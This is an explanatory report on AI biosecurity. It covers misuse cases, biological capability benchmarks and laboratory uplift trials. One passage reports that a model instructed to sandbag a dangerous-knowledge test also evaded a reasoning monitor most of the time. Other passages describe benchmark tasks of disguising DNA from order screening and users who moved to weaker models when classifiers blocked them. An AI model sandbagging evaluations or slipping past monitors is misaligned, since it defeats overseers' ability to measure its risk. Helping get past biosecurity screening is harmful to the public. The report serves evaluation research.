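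| A researcher at a credible institution | Help with experiments on a virus that could cause a pandemic | Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Early plans, with mostly clerical help over several weeks |
| A customer of an unauthorised reseller | A funding application for a state-associated laboratory to study how certain viruses evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 | A complete application in about an hour |
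| A researcher in a state-supported programme | New molecules based on toxins, with medicine as the stated aim | Not stated | A working system for generating designs |
| A researcher in a national programme | Computer redesigns of toxins | Not stated | Designs, and progress reports that deliberately obscured what the toxins were |

Anthropic banned the accounts. In the first case it also worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' location, and alerted other AI developers and governments. The platform's operator returned within days. Anthropic banned the toxin researchers because they had used Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Its classifiers had let most of the researchers' work through by design, because the classifiers are meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

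Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists in these cases intended harm, or regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* makes the much stronger claim that the researchers used AI "to develop biological weapons". When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

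A worrying request shows only what somebody wanted. To show that a model increased the danger, an investigator would also need to know that it answered correctly, that the scientist couldn't easily have got the answer elsewhere, and that the answer helped in the laboratory. In the case of the funding application written in an hour, the model did answer, and the answer may well have been correct. But a scientist at a specialist laboratory could presumably have written the application without AI, though more slowly, and a finished application doesn't show that the experiments would work. In the cyber cases, by contrast, investigators can often point to stolen data.

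The biological cases are also weak evidence of what the best models can do. The second researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones. This is evidence that the safeguards had an effect, but it is unknown how much a stronger model would have helped.

### Which attacker should developers test for?

The evidence that novices are the main danger comes mostly from official descriptions of the tools. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. An American advisory about attacks on industrial equipment, quoted by TechRadar, makes a similar point about scripts written by AI. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, gives an example from the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an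 AI agent to find a way in, and 90 minutes later the agent had found and exploited a flaw. The instructions were rudimentary, but this doesn't show that the attacker was a novice, because an expert in a hurry might have given the same ones. If novices are the main danger, the most useful tests are uplift studies in which beginners attack a realistic target.

There is better evidence of skilled people using models to work faster, including the Russian operation, the Chinese state-linked groups and, in biology, all five of Anthropic's cases. Most cyber thresholds don't cover such people. To measure the danger they pose, evaluators would time experts with and without a model, on networks with active defenders so that the tests also measure evading detection. In biology, they would need to measure whether a model speeds up trained researchers or replaces a rare specialist. Testing whether it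 can explain the basics to a beginner would reveal almost nothing about how much it helps scientists like those in Anthropic's report.

The autumn's cyber incidents best fit a third description, in which many ordinary attackers each try more targets than before. Some are the same skilled groups working at greater scale, and others are criminals. South Korean police, for example, arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. Most of the attacks were carried out with ARTEX. Evaluators testing for this threat would measure the cost of each successful break-in and how many targets one person can attack at once. They would also test models against poorly maintained systems. OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds refer to hardened or well-protected systems, so a model could fail every test against those and still be very useful to the people behind the recent rise in attacks.

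The harder tests still make sense because thresholds are meant for catastrophes, and many ordinary break-ins may never add up to one. But developers who rely on those tests alone shouldn't expect them to warn of a rise like this autumn's.

### What developers can't see

A developer can monitor only its own services, and even there it does not see everything. Anthropic found resellers that mixed many customers' requests in one account, attackers whose stolen keys made their activity look like a legitimate company's, and a platform that used a service for which Anthropic keeps no record of content. When Claude refused, some users switched to another company's model, where Anthropic could no longer track them.

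Openly released models are harder still to monitor, because their developers receive no logs when people run them on their own computers. The FBI found that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones, were the most common on the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled. Anthropic's cases may therefore reflect attackers who particularly want Claude more than attackers in general. Outsiders also can't measure misuse by counting copies of the tool. Researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, The Hacker News reports, but some belonged to researchers and professional testers, and the count would have missed panels on private networks.

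Detection also skews the evidence. The NCSC finds the current frameworks noisy and easy to spot, so quieter attackers are probably missing from its account. In biology, Anthropic suggests that people who openly state a harmful aim tend to be unsophisticated, while more capable ones can make each request look like normal research. Its five published cases include no novices, but this is weak evidence that there are none, since Anthropic selected the cases and designed its classifiers to stop novices.

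Catastrophes are too rare for a quiet period to be very informative. If AI-assisted catastrophes happened at random, on average once every ten years, there would still be an 82% chance of seeing none in two years. If they happened once every fifty years, the chance would be 96%. Two years without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help distinguish these rates.

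## How are models tested for dangerous biological ability?

Developers also measure biological ability directly, because records of misuse can't show how much a model could help with biological work. Their tests, from least to most realistic, are knowledge questions, problems involving laboratory procedures, long written tasks, and tasks in which a model operates software or a laboratory robot. The best models now outscore most human experts on most tests of whether a model could help a beginner make a known weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore treat these models as past the threshold for giving such help, and have put more effort into testing whether a model could help design something new.

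### Knowledge questions

The easiest test to run is an exam, such as WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model answered 84.8% of a sample of these questions correctly. In November 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, compared models on a wide range of biology benchmarks and found that the leading ones were already near or above expert level.

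SecureBio's World Class Bio test has 96 much harder questions, on knowledge that only a handful of specialists are likely to have. The model answers in its own words, and graders check for points the answer must contain and mistakes it must avoid. Excluding questions the models refused, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6% and the newer Astra scored 61.6%.

SecureBio also gives its questions to human specialists, who often answer only some of them. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio in April 2026, the model outscored every specialist except one, who had answered only two questions, both in their own field. A model can therefore outscore nearly all the experts overall and still do worse than a specialist on a problem in that specialist's field.

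A high score shows that a model has facts a beginner would struggle to find, but not that it can work out why an experiment failed or that a beginner would know what to ask.

### Troubleshooting laboratory work

OpenAI believes one of the main obstacles for a beginner is practical laboratory skill, especially know-how that isn't written down, so all four of its tests for known biological threats cover this skill. The most widely used of the four is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

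This scoring magnifies small differences in skill. If errors are independent, someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time would get about 23% of the questions right, while someone with 90% accuracy per statement would get about 53%.

SecureBio's 36 virologists averaged 22.1% on the test. Anthropic uses that average as its benchmark, while OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score that the top fifth of the virologists reached. The difference between the benchmarks hardly matters any more, because Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, and Astra scored 56%. Gaps of a few points between models also mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

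SecureBio left clearly hazardous material out of the test, so a high score shows general skill in virology. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that even an open model built for programming roughly matched the human experts. So either the experts' score is a low standard, or anyone can already download a model with this ability.

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tasks from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious mistake added and describes the failed result. The model has to say how to fix the procedure. The original questions are multiple-choice, but OpenAI asks for short written answers to 108 of them, which is harder and closer to what a user would need.

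OpenAI worried that models might have been trained on the published procedures, so it built TroubleshootingBench from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. If a procedure came from a publication, the scientist had to change several steps. The last of the four tests, developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions whose answers are meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure.

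| OpenAI's test | Human benchmark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% (top fifth of 36 virologists) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% (top fifth of 19 scientists with PhDs) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (top fifth of 12 scientists with PhDs) | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% (the experts' most common answer to each question) | 63.3% | 90.0% |

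The result in the last row depends on how refusals are counted. Before any adjustment, Astra's score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, well below the benchmark. OpenAI counts each refusal as a success to get an upper limit on the model's ability, which adds the equivalent of 16 correct answers. SecureBio instead leaves out refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in some adjusted scores to Astra's safety training, which makes it refuse more often, rather than to greater knowledge.

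A refusal can also contain useful help. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task, offered a safer alternative, and then gave information that solved part of the original problem. Scoring every such response as zero would underestimate the model's ability.

### Long written tasks

A model that can answer individual questions may still fail at a long project. Anthropic therefore uses two long-form virology tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, that require the model to design every stage of a complex process for acquiring a pathogen.

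Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. This is a fixed threshold rather than a human average, so it doesn't show how an expert would compare. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. These scores aren't records, since *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives a range of 0.79 to 1.00 across the models tested then.

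A high score shows that a model can produce a plan that satisfies the graders at each stage. Nobody carries out the plan, so mistakes that the graders miss go undetected. When experts probed Mythos 5.1 separately, they found quantities wrong by a factor of ten and figures the model had guessed. An experienced person could catch those mistakes, but the beginner in Anthropic's threat model might not.

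### Agents with software and robots

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could do biological work as agents, with programming tools and, for most tasks, web search. In the first task, an agent designs short pieces of DNA that a manufacturer could make and a laboratory could join together. In the second, it tries to disguise a sequence from the checks that manufacturers run on orders. In the third, it programs a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA. Software marks the results and gives partial credit.

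The human baseline took 175 hours of work by people with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in the field and two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours for each task and couldn't use AI.

| Task | Human average | Range for models that answered | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.70 to 1.00 | Three models refused at least half the time |
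| Getting past order checks | 0.22 (13 people) | 0.39 to 0.78 | Three models always refused; a fourth did so over 90% of the time |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 (9 people) | 0.51 to 1.00 | Rare |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, but on the second task this can be true only of the models that answered. The models did worst on that task, which has no published procedure. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which rarely refused, scored highest.

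The human scores probably understate what experts can do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally design DNA by hand or with a specialised program, and would have no reason to write Python. Some participants lost marks for faulty code, although the graders corrected simple typing errors. The comparison therefore shows only that models are better than many biologists at biology tasks set as programming problems.

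Most biological tests are done only on a computer, but Liu and colleagues also ran the robot task in a laboratory. They gave o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, the instructions for a commercial DNA-joining kit, photographs of the robot and the positions of the materials. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. When the program didn't start, a person copied the error message back to the model, which usually fixed the problem on the first attempt. All three runs worked, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA had joined correctly.

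The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that it didn't always check its own work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory a person kept giving it the errors until the program ran. The runs are good evidence that a model can direct one routine step with a helper present. But the supplier provided harmless test DNA with the kit, and a beginner would also have to handle the steps before and after this one, where things can go wrong without producing an error message.

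Automatic marking is another weakness of these tests. Anthropic plans to drop a related SecureBio test in which a model designs DNA for ten targets while getting past the checks on DNA orders. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of the ten. Anthropic doubts that the score is a good guide to whether the designs would work, because the marking may reject some valid approaches and accept some designs with no biological function. On a harder SecureBio test of the same ability, a version of Astra trained not to refuse produced the first answer to get full credit, but expert reviewers weren't sure it would be practical.

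### Shared and private tests

The Virology Capabilities Test is the closest thing the developers have to a common test. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic describing it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", and Anthropic and OpenAI both reported scores on it in September 2026. Both companies also use a newer test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, in which a model predicts whether altered outer shells of a virus used to deliver gene therapy will assemble properly.

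Google DeepMind is harder to compare because Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers CBRN risks, came out ten months before the other two companies' cards. SecureBio's results help fill the gap. By April 2026, SecureBio had found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every human expert on the virology test.

OpenAI has not published its tacit-knowledge questions, and only Anthropic reports results on the long-form virology tasks. Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data, but outsiders then have to rely on the company's account of the questions and marking. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked such accounts against STREAM, a list of 23 things that a report should disclose. For eight of these items, at least one company had fully met the standard on at least one test. The reporting on any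 single test was usually much worse than this combined best. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied to ProtocolQA.

Scores on the same test aren't always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used only the virology questions without images, and warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test.

### What replaced the saturated tests

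In May 2025, Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 included questions about bioweapons, LAB-Bench and short computing tasks in biology. The automated weapons tests for Mythos 5.1 included none of these. OpenAI is considering retiring its tacit-knowledge test, which it thinks may be saturated, and TroubleshootingBench, which it thinks is nearly saturated. But a TroubleshootingBench score of 48%, or 63% with refusals, is far below full marks. OpenAI may mean that the test adds little evidence about a threshold because it already treats its models as having reached it.

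SecureBio has written a second version of its virology test, on which Astra scored 57.7%, almost the same as on the first. Most of the other replacement tests measure whether models can help with novel weapons, which is the next threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI already apply safeguards against helping beginners with known weapons, so they have less need for a harder test of that ability.

OpenAI now uses four tests for dangerous biological ability, all with harmless stand-ins. Three are new and rely on unpublished experiments, so a model can't simply reproduce answers from its training data.

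| What the model predicts | OpenAI's provisional threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered gene-therapy virus shells assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How small changes affect a well-studied human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well certain animal viruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

OpenAI based the thresholds for the three new tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them was difficult. Astra scored clearly below all three. It came much closer to the threshold on the virus-shell test, although its score was almost exactly the same as that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

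OpenAI is retiring two older tests of biological design, both of which had flaws. In one, a model had to find the single protein out of five that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. Some early versions of Astra inferred this from a label left in the test software. With that information, a model could guess at random and be right 20% of the time, which is two-thirds of OpenAI's old 30% threshold. The released version of Astra scored zero. The other test used another AI model's predictions as the correct answers, so a model could have improved its score by learning to copy that model's mistakes.

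Anthropic's main addition is a task with Dyno in which the model designs RNA sequences. It was introduced in May 2026, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. Its human baseline is unusually strong. It comes from 57 people Dyno has tested since 2018, whom Anthropic places at the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Most other baselines come from scientists hired for a few hours, who may not try as hard.

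### Why failing shows more than passing

If guiding a beginner through making a weapon requires spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, a model that can't spot them can't provide that guidance. Being able to spot them doesn't show that a model could provide it, because the model may lack all the other abilities it needs.

Failing an easy test can be much stronger evidence about whether a model is dangerous than passing it. In a hypothetical case, a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the test is easy enough that 80% of safe models would pass, along with 99% of dangerous ones. A fail lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.6%, while a pass raises it only to about 12%. As safe models improve and nearly all of them pass, a pass provides almost no information.

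A low score on a test of dangerous ability is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on the WMDP questions, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly. Astra was following instructions, and Anthropic's monitoring found no sign that Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperformed, but OpenAI's result makes that finding less reassuring.

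The tested ability also has to be necessary, and developers don't seem confident that any of their tests meets that standard. Astra failed ProtocolQA even with its refusals counted as correct. If fixing published procedures were necessary, OpenAI could have ruled out its "high" level on that result alone. Instead, because Astra had passed the other three tests, OpenAI treated it as "high" as a precaution. This was sensible, since a model might help a beginner a great deal while missing many of ProtocolQA's questions. But it means that each test provides only some of the evidence, and someone has to decide how much each result counts.

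The new tests for novel weapons rely on the same logic. OpenAI argues that predicting the effects of small changes to a protein is easier than designing something new, so a poor score suggests that a model can't do the harder task either. When a model passes, OpenAI will have the harder job of determining whether it can design a weapon or only predict the effects of protein changes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its November model hadn't reached the threshold for novel weapons, but asks how high a score would have changed the company's mind.

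## How much does AI help people do biological work?

AI models help beginners a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but in the only large laboratory trial so far, they helped modestly at most. That trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar one with newer models.

### How an uplift study works

Uplift studies compare people who have AI models with a control group that has only the internet, because a model's test score can't show whether the person using it will ask the right questions or notice a wrong answer.

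Researchers should assign people to the groups at random. If volunteers could choose, the more confident computer users might pick the AI group, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of their skill from the effect of the model. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, though groups of five or ten can still end up quite unequal.

Graders shouldn't know which group each result came from. This matters most for written plans, where a grader who expects AI to help might mark the AI group's plans more generously. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, so they may try harder or give up sooner.

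Researchers should also register their main outcome publicly before they see any results. A study with several tasks and several ways of scoring them allows dozens of comparisons. At the usual standard of significance, about one comparison in twenty will show a difference even if the model has no effect, and researchers who haven't committed to one outcome can pick whichever looks best.

In 2023, students at MIT found that chatbots could name candidate pandemic pathogens, and suggest ways to get hold of them, within an hour, but this first well-known exercise had no control group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews controlled studies that OpenAI and RAND ran the following year. In OpenAI's study of 100 participants, those with GPT-4 were at most slightly more accurate than those with the internet alone, and the difference wasn't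 statistically significant. RAND found that access to a language model made no significant difference to how workable people's attack plans were. Both studies tested planning, with models that are now several generations old.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without help from a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

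### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. An independent statistician used a public source of random numbers to assign 77 people to a group with access to models and 76 to a control group.

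All participants had four hours of training in how to use language models before learning which group they were in. They then attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but the study's devices and network blocked AI tools. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some biological questions.

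The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks biologically separate so nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

Participants received a goal and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Two couriers collected both groups' samples and shuffled them so that the staff who judged them couldn't tell which group each sample came from.

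The registered main outcome was completing the three middle tasks, which the researchers call the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without them (6.6%).

The models seem to have helped most with keeping cells alive. In the group with models, 69% succeeded, against 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner, which was significant, and with fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, against 62.5% of the control group. That difference was significant, but people may stop attending because their work is going badly, so the regular attenders in the two groups may no longer be comparable. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons.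 If the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one significant result even if the models did nothing.

Two features of the trial might raise doubts about its results. The researchers lowered the standard for virus production after the study ended, because the materials they had supplied made the original standard unrealistic. They made the change before anyone analysing the results knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have used it to favour either group. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the trial, had a representative on the board that authorised publication, though the funders had no authority over the design.

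### What nine successes can show

Dividing 5.2% by 6.6% gives a risk ratio of 0.79, meaning that people with models finished about four-fifths as often as people without. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of people succeed without models, that corresponds to between 1.6% and 17% succeeding with them. The interval includes both 1, which would mean the models have no effect, and 2, which would mean they double the chance of success.

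The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. If three more people with access to models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38, and the headline might have been that AI helps novices.

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. Their pilot work suggested that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the group with models would finish. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with models to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

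After seeing the results, the researchers made a second estimate from all five tasks, using a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that people were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with AI as without it (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32.

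The second estimate moves the best guess from slight harm to modest help. It makes very large help unlikely, but it is consistent with both no effect and a doubling. It deserves less weight than a registered result because the researchers turned to it only after finding that few people had finished.

People with models also got further through the work. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them the group with models had a higher success rate than the group without. But anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the results are far from independent.

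Active Site's summary of its 2025 trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, claims "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about as much as the results support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives an idea of what a large effect would mean. Its forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Active Site's trial is good evidence against a fivefold effect from the models available in summer 2025.

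### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), found a larger gap between people with and without AI. Ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

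With groups this small, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. The final results are also unclear. After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The study reports three of five for the control group but describes only two successes, one at each attempt.

Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge this and call the study a pilot. They argue that because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation, studies like theirs should record in detail where people succeed and fail rather than aim for statistical significance. That is sensible for a study of ten people, but a developer deciding whether a model helps "significantly" needs some estimate of how much it helps, which detailed observation can't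 supply.

Their observations do show how the AI's advice can go wrong. An earlier version of the study used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, and it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that there is room for a model to help. Active Site's core sequence met that condition, but almost nobody with a model could complete it either. A useful task has to be just beyond what people can do alone, and researchers may not know whether a task is the right difficulty until they have run the study.

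### The same question on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much larger effects on computer-based work. They gave beginners problems from eight biology tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The study describes this as making novices 4.16 times more accurate, and Chan and colleagues repeat the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of answering correctly, where odds are right answers divided by wrong answers. An accuracy of 5% means one right answer for every 19 wrong, so the odds are 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or 18% accuracy, so the beginners were about three and a half times as accurate. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies is larger when accuracy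 is high. If the control group had got half its answers right, the same odds ratio would have meant 81% accuracy with models, which is only 1.6 times as high.

The average hides large differences between the tests.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
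| ABC-Bench, designing DNA pieces | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not reported |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not reported |

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight tests on which models didn't help. The researchers had given both groups the published paper describing the method, so participants only had to interpret it. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this test. Even so, the result suggests that much of the models' help on the other tests came from finding the right source, and that a beginner who already has the source may gain little.

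The design is weaker than Active Site's. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests. They switched between working with and without models in a fixed order, and the researchers did not assign them at random. The other 47, who had some programming experience, did the longer computing tasks, each either with models or without. Some participants had experience of testing language models or writing prompts, unlike most beginners. The experts in the table had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

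The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, they scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. The models gave direct answers to key questions to about 80% of the participants who used them. Some of the uplift on a multiple-choice test is therefore the model's own score, less the points novices lose by overruling it when it is right.

Almost 90% of participants with access to models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. However, the models dated from 2025, and developers have since added protections.

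### Why does the help shrink in the laboratory?

Low completion rates make the laboratory result uncertain, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. If control accuracy on the screen was exactly 5%, the interval from Zhang and colleagues implies that models made people 2.4 to 5.3 times as accurate. The upper end of the range for the pooled laboratory estimate is 2.62. The two ranges barely overlap, although Chan and colleagues rightly warn against comparing such different kinds of study too directly.

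The obvious explanation is that lab work takes hands-on skill. A chatbot can describe how to keep cells free of contamination, but the novice still has to do it. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because they could watch somebody else do the work.

The pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation very well. Keeping cells alive takes practical judgement, yet more than half of the control group managed it, and models helped most with this task. People with models did slightly worse than the control group at joining DNA, which begins with choosing the right pieces from a list, a step that takes no manual skill.

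Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined this task with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the failures that had looked like poor laboratory skill followed from earlier mistakes in choosing materials or methods. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 finished. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used them. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

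If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly were likely to be more careful or able than the others.

The models gave a lot of wrong advice, which the novices often couldn't recognise. Hong and colleagues found that people with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Asking more questions didn't seem to help either, since heavier users were no more successful at keeping cells alive. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became surer that models would have helped.

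The best-supported explanation is that models gave wrong advice that beginners couldn't catch, which is also the problem that better models are most likely to fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they think future trials could find more uplift. Chan and colleagues cite another analysis for the stronger claims that current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus and that people have overestimated the barrier of practical skill.

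Neither analysis put novices in a laboratory with the new models. Novices who get past one obstacle may fail at the next, and even if every participant had chosen correctly, more than half might still have failed at the hands-on part of joining DNA. A trial that gave some novices 2025 models and others 2026 models would show how much the age of the models matters. It needn't cost much more than repeating the Active Site trial. Luca Righetti, one of that trial's senior authors, writes for METR (2026) that the original cost $1.9 million and that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants.

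### Do trained scientists gain more?

People who can recognise bad advice should get more out of a model that gives both good and bad advice. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with university-level knowledge of biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Experts from neighbouring fields might use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mostly work faster. A well-resourced group may improve proportionally less than a novice but still become much more dangerous.

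In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial that partly tests this. PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Claude Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards.

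The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet. They still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. The best procedure had two, so none would have worked as written. In a previous trial, participants using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using Opus 4.6. But they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, so a difference of one failure between models doesn't mean much.

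Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable. That threshold is reasonable for an early warning, but an average of 1.8 failures still falls short of a working procedure. If each of the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, a person who averaged 1.8 would avoid all of them about 15% of the time, and a person who averaged 4.3 would do so less than 1% of the time.

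Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the procedure by itself, as an agent with extra tools. Its five attempts averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used the model. As with the novices on the screen, human involvement didn't clearly improve the result, even though the biologists had doctorates.

In a second trial, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they noticed that the model would elaborate on an unworkable idea without flagging its problems. Leading specialists who worked with the model, by contrast, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. The model may therefore be most useful to people who can already judge whether an idea is workable. Anthropic's specialists often had the opposite impression, that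 it helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one pointed out that they might be missing its mistakes outside their own fields.

Later tests used more capable models but relied more on opinion. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it didn't think the model had reached the threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR's reviewers note that Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Mythos 5.1, depended mostly on tests with people.

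In November, Anthropic reported results, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, from teams of experts who had used Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours without the model. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

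These figures suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time, but estimates of what people could have done alone can't replace a control group. Active Site's participants who had used models disagreed with those who hadn't about how helpful the models were. An expert may also save two weeks on a plan that then fails in the laboratory.

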